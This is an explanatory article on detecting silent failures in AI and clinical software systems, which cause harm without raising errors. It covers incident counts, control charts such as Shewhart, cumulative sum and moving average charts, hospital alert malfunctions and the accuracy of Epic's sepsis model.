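# Detecting harm when an AI system raises no errors and every component works as designed

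## Harm without an error message, and how detection is measured

A silent failure is harmful or wrong behaviour by a computer system that triggers no error, crash or alert in the existing monitoring. Ordinary monitoring counts events that a machine can recognise as faults, such as requests that return an error code, programs that stop and replies that arrive late. AI systems produce decisions and text, and a bad decision arrives in the same format as a good one and just as quickly. Finding bad decisions takes statistics and follow-up as well as software engineering.

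In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over how it decided who got a loan and on what terms. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), one of its models used the average loan default rate associated with the applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A refusal is a valid output for a lending model, so it raises no error, and the pattern is visible only to someone who compares results between groups. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to run this test. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates the company's AI underwriting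 to 2014, so the harm, if the state was right, could have lasted up to eleven years.

### Three sources of harm in a working system

Well before current AI, engineers had worked out how a system can cause harm when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues from definitions that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A component fails when it does not meet its requirements, and reliability is the probability that it meets them over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The definition of reliability does not include losses, so a system can be highly reliable and still dangerous. It can also be unreliable and safe, as when operators depart from a written procedure that would have caused an accident.

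Those definitions leave room for harm in three places: in the requirements, between the components, and in the "given conditions".

Requirements can specify the wrong thing. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. A gauge on output measures only the mission. Similarly, in the Earnest case as alleged, the model's mission was to predict default, and fair treatment was a constraint that nobody measured.

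Parts that each meet their specification can also interact badly, which is how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. When the craft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which were normal for that hardware. The software treated signals from the legs as proof of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines too early.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a very similar case among the failures of a personal assistant built on large language models, which Wu had run continuously since March 2026. After finishing a task, the assistant wrote "task complete" notes into a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The underlying software reserved that filename, and any content in the file switched on a protocol under which the model answered with a fixed token if nothing needed attention. Another component stripped that token from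 outgoing messages. Every component worked as designed, but for 13 hours every message the user sent got an empty reply.

The third source is a change in the world. A specification is valid under certain conditions, and a model can keep meeting it after those conditions change. For a company that rents its model, the supplier is part of those conditions. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, followed instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although no update had been announced. Forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and Bajaj reports that no production alert fired.

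These boundaries are not very firm. Peter Ladkin, in a paper on classifying the components of complex systems, points out that whether an accident counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system. For example, one could just as well call the loss of the Mars lander a wrong specification, because someone had told its software engineers that leg signals would indicate touchdown. The labels are still useful for deciding where to look, since tests of single parts can pass in all three situations.

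The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They note that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures and treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy. They also argue that a shipowner can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a monitor that measures harm has an advantage over a test for a known bug, because its designer doesn't need to foresee the cause.

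### How common silent failures are

Bajaj provides the most direct count of silent incidents. She collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems, academic papers and press reports, and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user complaint revealed the problem. Her figures vary by type of failure.

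| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (the measuring system is itself broken) | 5 | 5 | 720 |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 72 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Integration of model and application | 10 | 4 | 48 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Bajaj also defines the idea formally. For a system in a failing state *s* and the set *M* of monitors that its operator has deployed, her detectability function δ(*s*, *M*) equals 1 if at least one monitor gives a reading outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. She calls a failure with δ = 0 "evaluation-blind". Now let *M*\* be every measurement that someone could build from the signals the system exposes. If δ(*s*, *M*\*) is also 0, the blindness is structural. No available signal could have revealed the failure, so the operator needs a new kind of measurement, such as people judging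 the outputs. If δ(*s*, *M*\*) is 1, the blindness is incidental, meaning that a monitor could have detected the failure but nobody had installed it. Her example is a model whose operator never configured a simple pattern search for personal data in its outputs.

The distinction between structural and incidental blindness matters because the remedies differ, but it is hard to apply in practice. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a coding error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The error corrupted the training updates while the usual curves looked healthy, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of per-token ratios as another way to catch it. The training run could compute those ratios, which would make the blindness incidental.

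The 53% figure warrants considerable caution. Bajaj is one independent researcher who picked the incidents by hand and labelled all of them herself. A second annotator, an engineer at Meta, agreed with her on all 20 incidents in a subsample, but he checked only the type of failure, not the "silent" label, and he wrote one of the papers she cites. The five evaluation failures are silent by her definition; without them the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. The set also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, in operation from 1999, which few people would call AI. Elsewhere in the paper, the result of one worked example is ten times what the paper's formula gives. Even if the sample were random, 36 cases would only narrow the true share to between about 37% and 68%.

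The sample of failures is biased in both directions. Outages that engineers fix within the hour seldom reach a court, which raises the share of sampled failures that raised no error. But any sample also misses the failures that nobody has noticed yet, and this lowers that share.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) makes the second point about bug reports in general. It catalogues loud and silent faults in gateways, the software that passes requests between an application and several AI providers. A loud failure produces a signal that standard monitoring picks up, such as a server error, a crash or a rejected request. A silent one returns HTTP 200, the web's success code, and passes every health check, but the content is wrong. Two of the five entries are silent. One appeared in a stress test when Pandey and Singh raised the number of simultaneous conversations from 5 to 100. Conversations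 began to overwrite one another's history, and the share that kept their continuity fell from nearly all to about 28%, with HTTP 200 on every request. They noticed only because they happened to be measuring continuity. Five entries are too few to support a percentage, and Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway firm, found two of the five themselves. Their explanation for the small number, that engineers report the bugs that monitoring shows them, is still reasonable.

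Microsoft's internal records give a much larger sample and a lower figure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the high-severity incidents it studied closely, 14.5% were cases of "invalid inference", in which the service returned a bad result without any error. Across the wider set, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, against 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap reflects the immaturity of the generative AI services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview. A human report also does not prove that a failure was silent, because a customer may have been reporting an error message. At most, these sources support a rough estimate that silent failures make up about a seventh to a half of recorded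 serious incidents, with an unknown number unrecorded.

Wu's data cannot add to that estimate because he kept only silent incidents, 22 in all. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. When Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, he found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them. For months, 67 checks had passed every time without running any code. The data come from one man's system, its own operators classified the incidents, and an AI model helped with the write-up, so the percentages may not apply to a large company.

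### Four kinds of observation

Error logs leave out most of what matters here, and the main alternatives differ in what they observe.

A control chart plots a statistic of the running system over time, such as the number of alerts the system issues each day, and triggers an alarm when the statistic crosses a set limit. Because the statistic is an aggregate, the chart can show that the system's behaviour has changed even if nobody knows which output was wrong.

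An outcome audit compares a system's decisions with what later happened to the people or markets affected. This makes it suited to detecting a specification that had the wrong objective from the start, though auditors can't do it until the consequences have occurred.

A canary input is a test input with a known expected response, which an operator sends to the live system at regular intervals. Because the input is fixed, a different response suggests a change in the system rather than in its users.

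Activation monitoring compares a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, with those from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. Because it examines the processing behind an answer, it might flag an unusual case even when the output looks ordinary.

### Delay, false alarms and run length

Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a harmful change and the first correct alarm. A person can raise that alarm. In Wu's system, failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days, and a reader usually caught them. Counting cases is often more informative than counting hours. Thirteen hours of empty replies left one user without his assistant for a day, but in a service with a million conversations a day, the same 13 hours would affect about 540,000 conversations.

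The false alarm rate is how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. It should be stated with a unit, such as per check, per day or per request. A rate of 1% per check produces a false alarm about every 100 days if the check runs daily, and about every four days if it runs hourly. Published rates are not always defined this way. Chen and colleagues report false alarm rates of 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for other services, but they measure the share of monitor-raised incidents that turned out to be false, which depends on how many real incidents there were.

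Average run length is the average number of checks until the first alarm. Suppose each check has the same probability *p* of raising an alarm, independently of the others. The first alarm then comes at check *k* with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) × *p*, and the average of *k* is 1/*p*. If *p* is 1% when nothing is wrong, the average run length is 100 checks. If a harmful change raises *p* to 20%, the average run length drops to 5 checks, which is the average detection delay. A good detector has a long average run length when nothing is wrong and a short one after a harmful change.

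The same setting usually determines both how quickly a monitor detects a problem and how often it raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues show a Microsoft monitor that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter window would make it react sooner but also raise more false alarms, each of which takes an engineer away from a real incident. No threshold or window would let it detect a fluent wrong answer, because it counts only failed calls.

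### Rare harm and the base rate

The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful. It limits how well any detector can identify individual harmful cases, often more than people expect.

Take an AI service that handles a million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones sounds excellent. It will produce 95 true alarms a day and 9,999 false ones, so 0.94% of its alarms are real. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* per conversation, the share of alarms that are real is

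*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

At two minutes each, one day's alarms would take reviewers about 336 hours, enough work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

Even if the detector caught every case of harm, still only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to what the first has flagged, would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones if the two made their mistakes independently, which they probably would not if they had learned from similar data.

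When harm is more common, a larger share of a detector's alarms are real. In Massachusetts, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 state test essays, according to a summary of Boston.com's report, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. That is 1 in 536, and at this base rate about 15% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A teacher in Lowell exposed the fault when she read her students' essays and saw that the scores made no sense. On re-rating, one essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The statewide average would have been little help in finding the fault, because even if every affected essay had lost six points, the average would have fallen by only about a hundredth of a point.

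Counting alarms instead of reading them can also miss an increase in harm. If harmful conversations in the million-a-day service doubled overnight from 100 to 200, the daily number of alarms would rise from about 10,094 to 10,188. Chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about 100 from one day to the next, so the doubling would not stand out on any single day.

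## Control charts and the hospital alerts that stopped firing

Daily counts are more informative when each covers one narrow rule and someone adds up the evidence over weeks. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had such counts for years before anyone examined them. Its electronic health record ran 201 alerts that reminded doctors of tests and drugs a patient seemed to need, and it logged every firing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four malfunctions in these alerts, two of which had lasted more than a year.

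The first failure involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for 40. In February 2013 Adam Wright was demonstrating the system for a comparison of vendors' products and happened to pick this alert. It did not fire for several test patients who plainly qualified. Staff fixed the rule the next day, about 39 months after the code change.

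The decline was hard to see because it was slow. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. It missed only people who started the drug after the change, and because the alert applied only after a year on the drug, the fault had no effect for the first twelve months. The number of alerts then fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped treatment and patients with the new code replaced them.

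To estimate how many alerts were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for growth over time and lower weekend volume, and projected it across the faulty period. The model predicted 33,293 alerts, but only 23,519 fired, a shortfall of 9,774 (29%). One patient can trigger the alert many times, so the missing alerts involved fewer than 9,774 patients. The study counted alerts, not cases of thyroid disease, and some doctors presumably ordered the test without a reminder, so the harm to patients is unknown.

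These alerts use hand-written rules, not machine learning. They are still a good model of silent failure in AI systems, because the software ran the rules as written and only the number of alerts changed.

### Missing alerts and spurious ones

After the failed demonstration, the team graphed the daily count for every active alert and inspected the graphs by eye. The four malfunctions they describe differ mainly in whether the count rose or fell.

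| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test on amiodarone | Changed drug code | About 39 months | 9,774 missing | A failed demonstration |
| Lead test for 2-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Graphs of past counts |
| Reminders across the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users |
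| Antiplatelet drugs in heart disease | Faulty drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users |

The lead alert stopped in 2009 because someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match. The system treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. In 2011 someone removed the conditions and the alert resumed, more than a year before Wright and colleagues noticed the malfunction. The official change log recorded neither edit, and a second, automatic log had a bug, so they had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

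Nobody needed a graph to spot the problem with the software upgrade, because users complained at once when it produced reminders for a healthy two-month-old boy to have a mammogram and a Pap smear. Users also complained quickly when the antiplatelet alert began recommending aspirin and similar drugs to patients who already took them, but the hospital's teams took several weeks to find the cause.

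Hospitals depend on users' reports to find malfunctioning alerts. A doctor who sees an absurd alert can report it, but usually has no reason to suspect that an alert is missing. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing reports of how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The officers volunteered through a mailing list, so they may not be typical. They could also only report malfunctions that somebody had found, so the survey probably leaves out many alerts that stopped firing.

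### Three kinds of control chart

Statistical process control began in factories, where engineers wanted to separate real changes in a production line from ordinary variation. The same arithmetic applies to alert counts. If a working alert fires an average of 100 times a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a fault that cuts the average to 90 shifts it by one standard deviation.

The physicist Walter Shewhart introduced the simplest chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. It has a centre line at the healthy average and limits three standard deviations above and below, here at 130 and 70. Any day outside the limits triggers an alarm. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a healthy day falls outside with a probability of 0.27%, and SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, converts this into one false alarm every 370 observations on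 average. After the fault, the lower limit of 70 is only two standard deviations below the new average of 90. The chance of an alarm rises to about 2.3% a day, and the chart takes about 44 days on average to signal. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the probability of no alarm on a given day is

β = Φ(3 − δ) − Φ(−3 − δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the average run length is 1/(1 − β). JMP, another software maker, works through a shift of 0.6 standard deviations and gets 119 samples.

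Shewhart's chart is slow to detect small shifts because it compares each day with the limit separately. Thirty days in a row at 88 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but none of them would cross the limit.

The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence. To detect a rise it computes

*S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + *x*_t − target − *k*),

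where *x*_t is today's count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm comes when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. To detect a fall, a second sum adds target − *k* − *x*_t each day instead, and a two-sided chart runs both. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 standard deviations, which here means 5 and 50 alerts.

Suppose the counts on the four days after the fault are 92, 85, 97 and 88. The lower sum changes by 3, 10, −2 and 7, reaching 18. No single day's count is remarkable, but the sum is already more than a third of the way to the threshold of 50. With a true average of 90, the sum grows by about 5 a day and should reach the threshold in about ten days. SigmaXL gives the exact average as 10.38 days. When nothing is wrong, the two-sided chart raises a false alarm every 465 days on average, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. It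 therefore detects this fault about four times as fast as Shewhart's chart and also raises fewer false alarms.

The value of *k* determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) sets *k* to half the shift that the operator wants to catch. No other chart with the same false alarm rate then detects that shift sooner on average. This does not hold for larger shifts, as the run lengths for the example show.

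| Fall in the daily average | Shewhart, days to alarm | Cumulative sum, days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 5 alerts | 155 | 38 |
| 10 alerts | 44 | 10 |
| 20 alerts | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 alerts | 2.0 | 2.6 |

An exponentially weighted moving average performs about as well as the cumulative sum on small shifts, and many people find it easier to read. Its formula is

*z*_t = λ*x*_t + (1 − λ)*z*_(t−1),

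with λ between 0 and 1. As ISO (2011), the international standards body, describes it, every point draws on all earlier observations but gives less weight to older ones. Averaging reduces the noise: in the long run the standard deviation of *z* is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is that of the daily counts. With λ = 0.2 this is a third of 10, or 3.3 alerts, so three-sigma limits lie at 90 and 110 instead of 70 and 130. After the fault, *z* drifts down towards 90 and crosses the limit after about 11 days on average. False alarms come about every 560 days.

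Hospitals could also make their charts more sensitive after software upgrades, when alerts are most likely to break. In Wright and colleagues' survey, 18 of the 29 officers linked malfunctions to upgrades of the health record software. A cumulative sum normally starts at zero, but an operator can restart it after an upgrade at *h*/2, halfway to the alarm threshold. SigmaXL finds that this shortens the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift that is present from the restart from 10.38 observations to 6.35. It also shortens the average time to a false alarm, to about 430 observations.

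### What the false alarms cost a hospital

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried control charts on five years of counts for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. Kassakian first inspected every alert's history by eye and picked out 21 that looked wrong. On investigation, four proved to be malfunctions and eight were expected changes, such as a clinic seeing fewer of the relevant patients. The other nine remained unresolved.

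They then applied Shewhart charts with extra rules. These charts also raised an alarm if two of three consecutive points lay more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, if eight points in a row fell on one side of the average, or if six in a row rose or fell steadily. Among the alerts with a usable history, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that Kassakian had picked out, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so 29% of flagged alerts matched his judgement.

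The 29% measures agreement with one reviewer's visual judgment, and it overstates how many flagged alerts had confirmed faults, because most of what he picked out was not a confirmed fault. The 62 flagged alerts included three of the four confirmed malfunctions, so only about 5% of them had a confirmed malfunction. The true share could be higher, because nobody investigated the 44 flagged alerts he did not pick out, and nine anomalies remain unexplained.

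The low base rate of malfunctions explains most of this. Kassakian and colleagues examined 8,300 months of alert history that included four malfunctions, which would mean about 1.2 a year in a hospital with 201 alerts. If that hospital ran a two-sided cumulative sum chart for each alert, and each chart gave a false alarm every 465 days, it would get about 158 false alarms a year, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real.

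As the threshold *h* rises, the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to *h*. Raising *h* from 5 to 7.5 standard deviations would cut the false alarms to about 13 a year across the whole hospital, and about one alarm in twelve would be real. The average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift would increase from 10 days to about 15, which is still far less than 39 months. The higher threshold seems a better first step for a hospital that has no monitoring, because staff would learn to ignore a chart that gave too many false alarms.

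Quick alarms also make the cause easier to find. Kassakian and colleagues could not explain nine anomalies, which they attributed partly to the anomalies' age. Some of the changes were up to five years old, and their system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it. One confirmed malfunction remained puzzling even though its exact date was known. In October 2010 someone widened the list of drugs that would suppress a heart disease alert, which should have made it fire less often, but the number of alerts at least doubled.

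### Weekends and influenza seasons

All these run lengths assume that healthy counts vary randomly around a constant average, but hospital counts don't. For example, an alert might fire 120 times on each weekday and 50 times on each weekend day, for an average of 100 a day. If an analyst calculates the standard deviation from all days together, the weekly swing inflates it to about 33. The lower limit falls to near zero, and a weekday with 10 alerts instead of 120 would trigger no alarm. If the analyst keeps the standard deviation at 10, nearly every Saturday and Sunday triggers a false alarm.

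The usual remedy is to remove the pattern first. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, split each alert's history into a weekly cycle, a slow trend and a remainder, and discard the weekly cycle. They then look at the last 14 days. For every possible date *c* in that window they compare two explanations of the data, one with a single average throughout and one whose average changes at *c*. The score is the largest gain in log-likelihood from allowing a change:

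*r*\* = max over *c* of (log *L*_c − log *L*_0).

The researchers chose a short window because a cumulative sum needs a fixed reference value, and the normal firing rate of many alerts drifts over the years.

Yearly cycles are harder, because five years of data contain only five of them. At the Oregon hospital, staff turned off the influenza vaccination alerts after each season and turned them back on by hand in the autumn. One of these alerts, meant to stop patients going home without a vaccine that a doctor had already ordered, stayed off for the whole of the 2011–2012 and 2014–2015 seasons. The analyst who normally reactivated it was on leave both times. Kassakian found the gap by eye because he knew when influenza alerts should fire. A chart with one constant average does not account for the season, and a count of zero is normal for that alert in July.

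### Detectors tested on known malfunctions

The Boston group later tested more elaborate statistics. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) ran six detectors on the histories of four alerts already known to have malfunctioned. The alerts recommended lead tests for children, aspirin for coronary artery disease, pneumococcal vaccination for adults with weak immune systems, and thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone. Several of the detectors were change-point models, which search a history for dates when the average shifts. Another, ARIMA, predicts each count from the preceding ones and flags large errors as anomalies.

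Five of the six detectors caught the lead and vaccination malfunctions. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, which compares medians before and after a possible change, caught the amiodarone malfunction. In their summary of results, Ray and colleagues don't report that any detector caught both the lead and amiodarone malfunctions, or that any caught the aspirin malfunction. A hospital that relied on only one of these methods could therefore miss an important kind of failure. However, the experiment tested sensitivity on only four alerts, all with known faults, so it reveals little about how often the detectors would raise false alarms on working alerts. The summary also doesn't include how long detection took.

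*Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Liu, Wright and colleagues, provides better evidence on delay and false alarms. The study used about five years of counts from a large teaching hospital, covering 14 alerts that had undergone 22 known changes. Its detector checks whether each day's count is best explained by no change, a one-day spike, or a lasting change of level. Since a spike and a lasting change look identical on the first day, the detector waits one more day to distinguish them. The average delay was 3.3 days when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of normal days, and 1.2 days when it allowed them on 5%.

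Those delays are much shorter than the ten days in the worked example, but the false alarm rates are much higher. A rate of 1% per alert per day means about two false alarms a day in a hospital with 201 alerts, and 5% means about ten. Many of the real changes were probably also larger than one standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues simulated changes in otherwise healthy alerts, their method did well if the count doubled or halved, but every method they tried performed close to random guessing if the count rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth.

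A fall of a sixth matters if the alert concerns a dangerous drug, and these methods would have had even more trouble detecting the failure of the amiodarone alert. Over the 27 months in which alerts could go missing, an average of about 12 a day were missing, out of about 28 expected. If the shortfall grew steadily, the number missing each day rose by less than 0.5 over any 14-day window. A detector that compares this week with last week would have found almost no change, and a baseline that adapts to recent data would have fallen along with the alerts.

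A cumulative sum with a fixed target would probably have detected the malfunction. If the daily counts varied about as much as random independent events do, with a standard deviation of about 5, the chart would have signalled roughly four months after the first missed alert. This estimate is rough because real counts are noisier, but it suggests that the hospital could have ended the malfunction almost two years sooner with a simple chart. However, alert volumes tend to grow as a hospital does, and with a fixed target that growth can hide a fault or trigger false alarms. The sensible compromise is to run both kinds of detector on each alert, one for sudden changes and one for slow decline, with thresholds high enough to keep the combined false alarms manageable.

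Hospitals seem to have been slow to adopt any of this. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a 2024 interview study in an Australian health district, a member of a clinical informatics team said "you don't have anything that can alert you" and described relying on clinicians' reports. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) does describe large-scale screening. It covers 51 million alert events from six months at one organisation and uses trends to pick out emerging problems, but it deals largely with alerts that interrupt doctors and that doctors then override. A search that starts from such events favours alerts that fire too often, because an alert that has stopped firing produces no events to examine.

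Control charts have also found unreported faults in hospital equipment. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* (Serafini, Al-Hallaq and colleagues, 2026) applied them to routine treatment and scheduling data for radiotherapy machines and found downtime that was missing from the manual reports. As with the alerts, the data already existed for another purpose, and staff could read them without waiting for patients' outcomes, which are usually needed to check a predictive model's accuracy.

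### Alerts that never had a good baseline

Every control chart requires a reference period when the system worked. Kassakian and colleagues could use theirs on only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the other 72 had no stable period that was long enough. This problem arises partly from choosing the reference period retrospectively. A hospital that checks an alert's behaviour at launch can use the verified count as its reference, instead of searching old data for a stable period and assuming that the alert was working then.

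It is risky to assume that an alert was working during the baseline period. If the Boston hospital had begun charting its lead alert in 2010, the baseline would have been zero alerts a day, and the chart would have raised no alarm until the day in 2011 when the alert started working again.

An alert that was broken from its first day is the hardest for a control chart to detect, because its count may never change. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classifies 68 malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States, and lists the difficulty of designing and building an alert correctly in the first place among the recurring causes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the ways patients take drugs. A common cause was a list that included routes, such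 as application to the skin, by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. If the original list leads a rule to treat a cream as equivalent to a tablet, the alert may, from the start, warn about a harmless prescription or fail to fire because the rule counts the patient as already treated.

Finding these faults requires an expected count from another source. For the thyroid alert, an analyst could use pharmacy records to find patients who had taken amiodarone for a year, use laboratory records to see which of them had no recent test, and compare that number with the number of patients for whom the alert fired. This would have exposed the changed code as soon as the first new patients qualified. It would work just as well for an alert that had never fired correctly, as long as the analyst did not repeat the rule's mistake in the comparison. But every alert needs a separate query,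 and Kassakian and colleagues judged this too much work for their 226 alerts because each had its own combination of patients, staff and departments.

A simpler comparison uses neighbours. The Boston hospital had separate lead alerts for children aged one, two, three and four, and only the alert for two-year-olds stopped firing. Comparing the four counts would have revealed the gap without any history. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* applies a similar idea to English medical practices, using a cumulative sum to follow each practice's position relative to all the others. A bad influenza season affects most practices at once, so it should not move one practice's position very much. The method will not reveal a fault that every neighbour shares. If several hospitals install the same faulty rule from one supplier, their counts will agree even though they are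 all wrong.

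## Drift detectors and hospital risk models whose patients changed

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it. The first version was a regression model that scored every patient every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more could trigger an alert. Epic had fitted it to past patients, so its accuracy depended on future patients resembling them.

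In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
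|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Three weeks after the first case, daily alerts were 43% higher than three weeks before it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A Shewhart chart of these weekly figures would have detected the change, but how soon depends on which figure it plots. In the eight weeks before the first case, the number of alerts averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, which puts the upper limit at 1,047. The count first crossed that limit in the week beginning on day 21, when Michigan's nurses were already complaining. The share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with an upper limit of 10.3%,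 and crossed its limit two weeks earlier than the count because it wasn't held down by the falling number of patients. A single hospital's figures would be noisier than these pooled ones, so its chart would need wider limits.

It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 also causes fever, so a fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which left a sicker group of patients. Cancellations cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would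 have covered 14% of the remaining patients, rather than the observed 21%. The rest of the rise must reflect sicker patients, spurious alerts or both, and counting alerts cannot distinguish between them.

### A model that was weak before the pandemic

Michigan's researchers also looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, before COVID-19. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it issued alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight people to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. On average, the model wrongly flagged about 19 patients a day in one health system. It added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients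 with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The study found an AUROC of 0.63 for the model, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted. That seems the fairer test, since an alert is of little use to a doctor already treating the patient.

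Epic disputed the findings. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports its argument that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The point about the threshold is correct but is a weak defense of the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold.

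Any drift detector would have missed this weakness because nothing had drifted. The model had been in use for up to three years before the evaluation appeared in 2021, and only a comparison with outcomes showed how poorly it worked.

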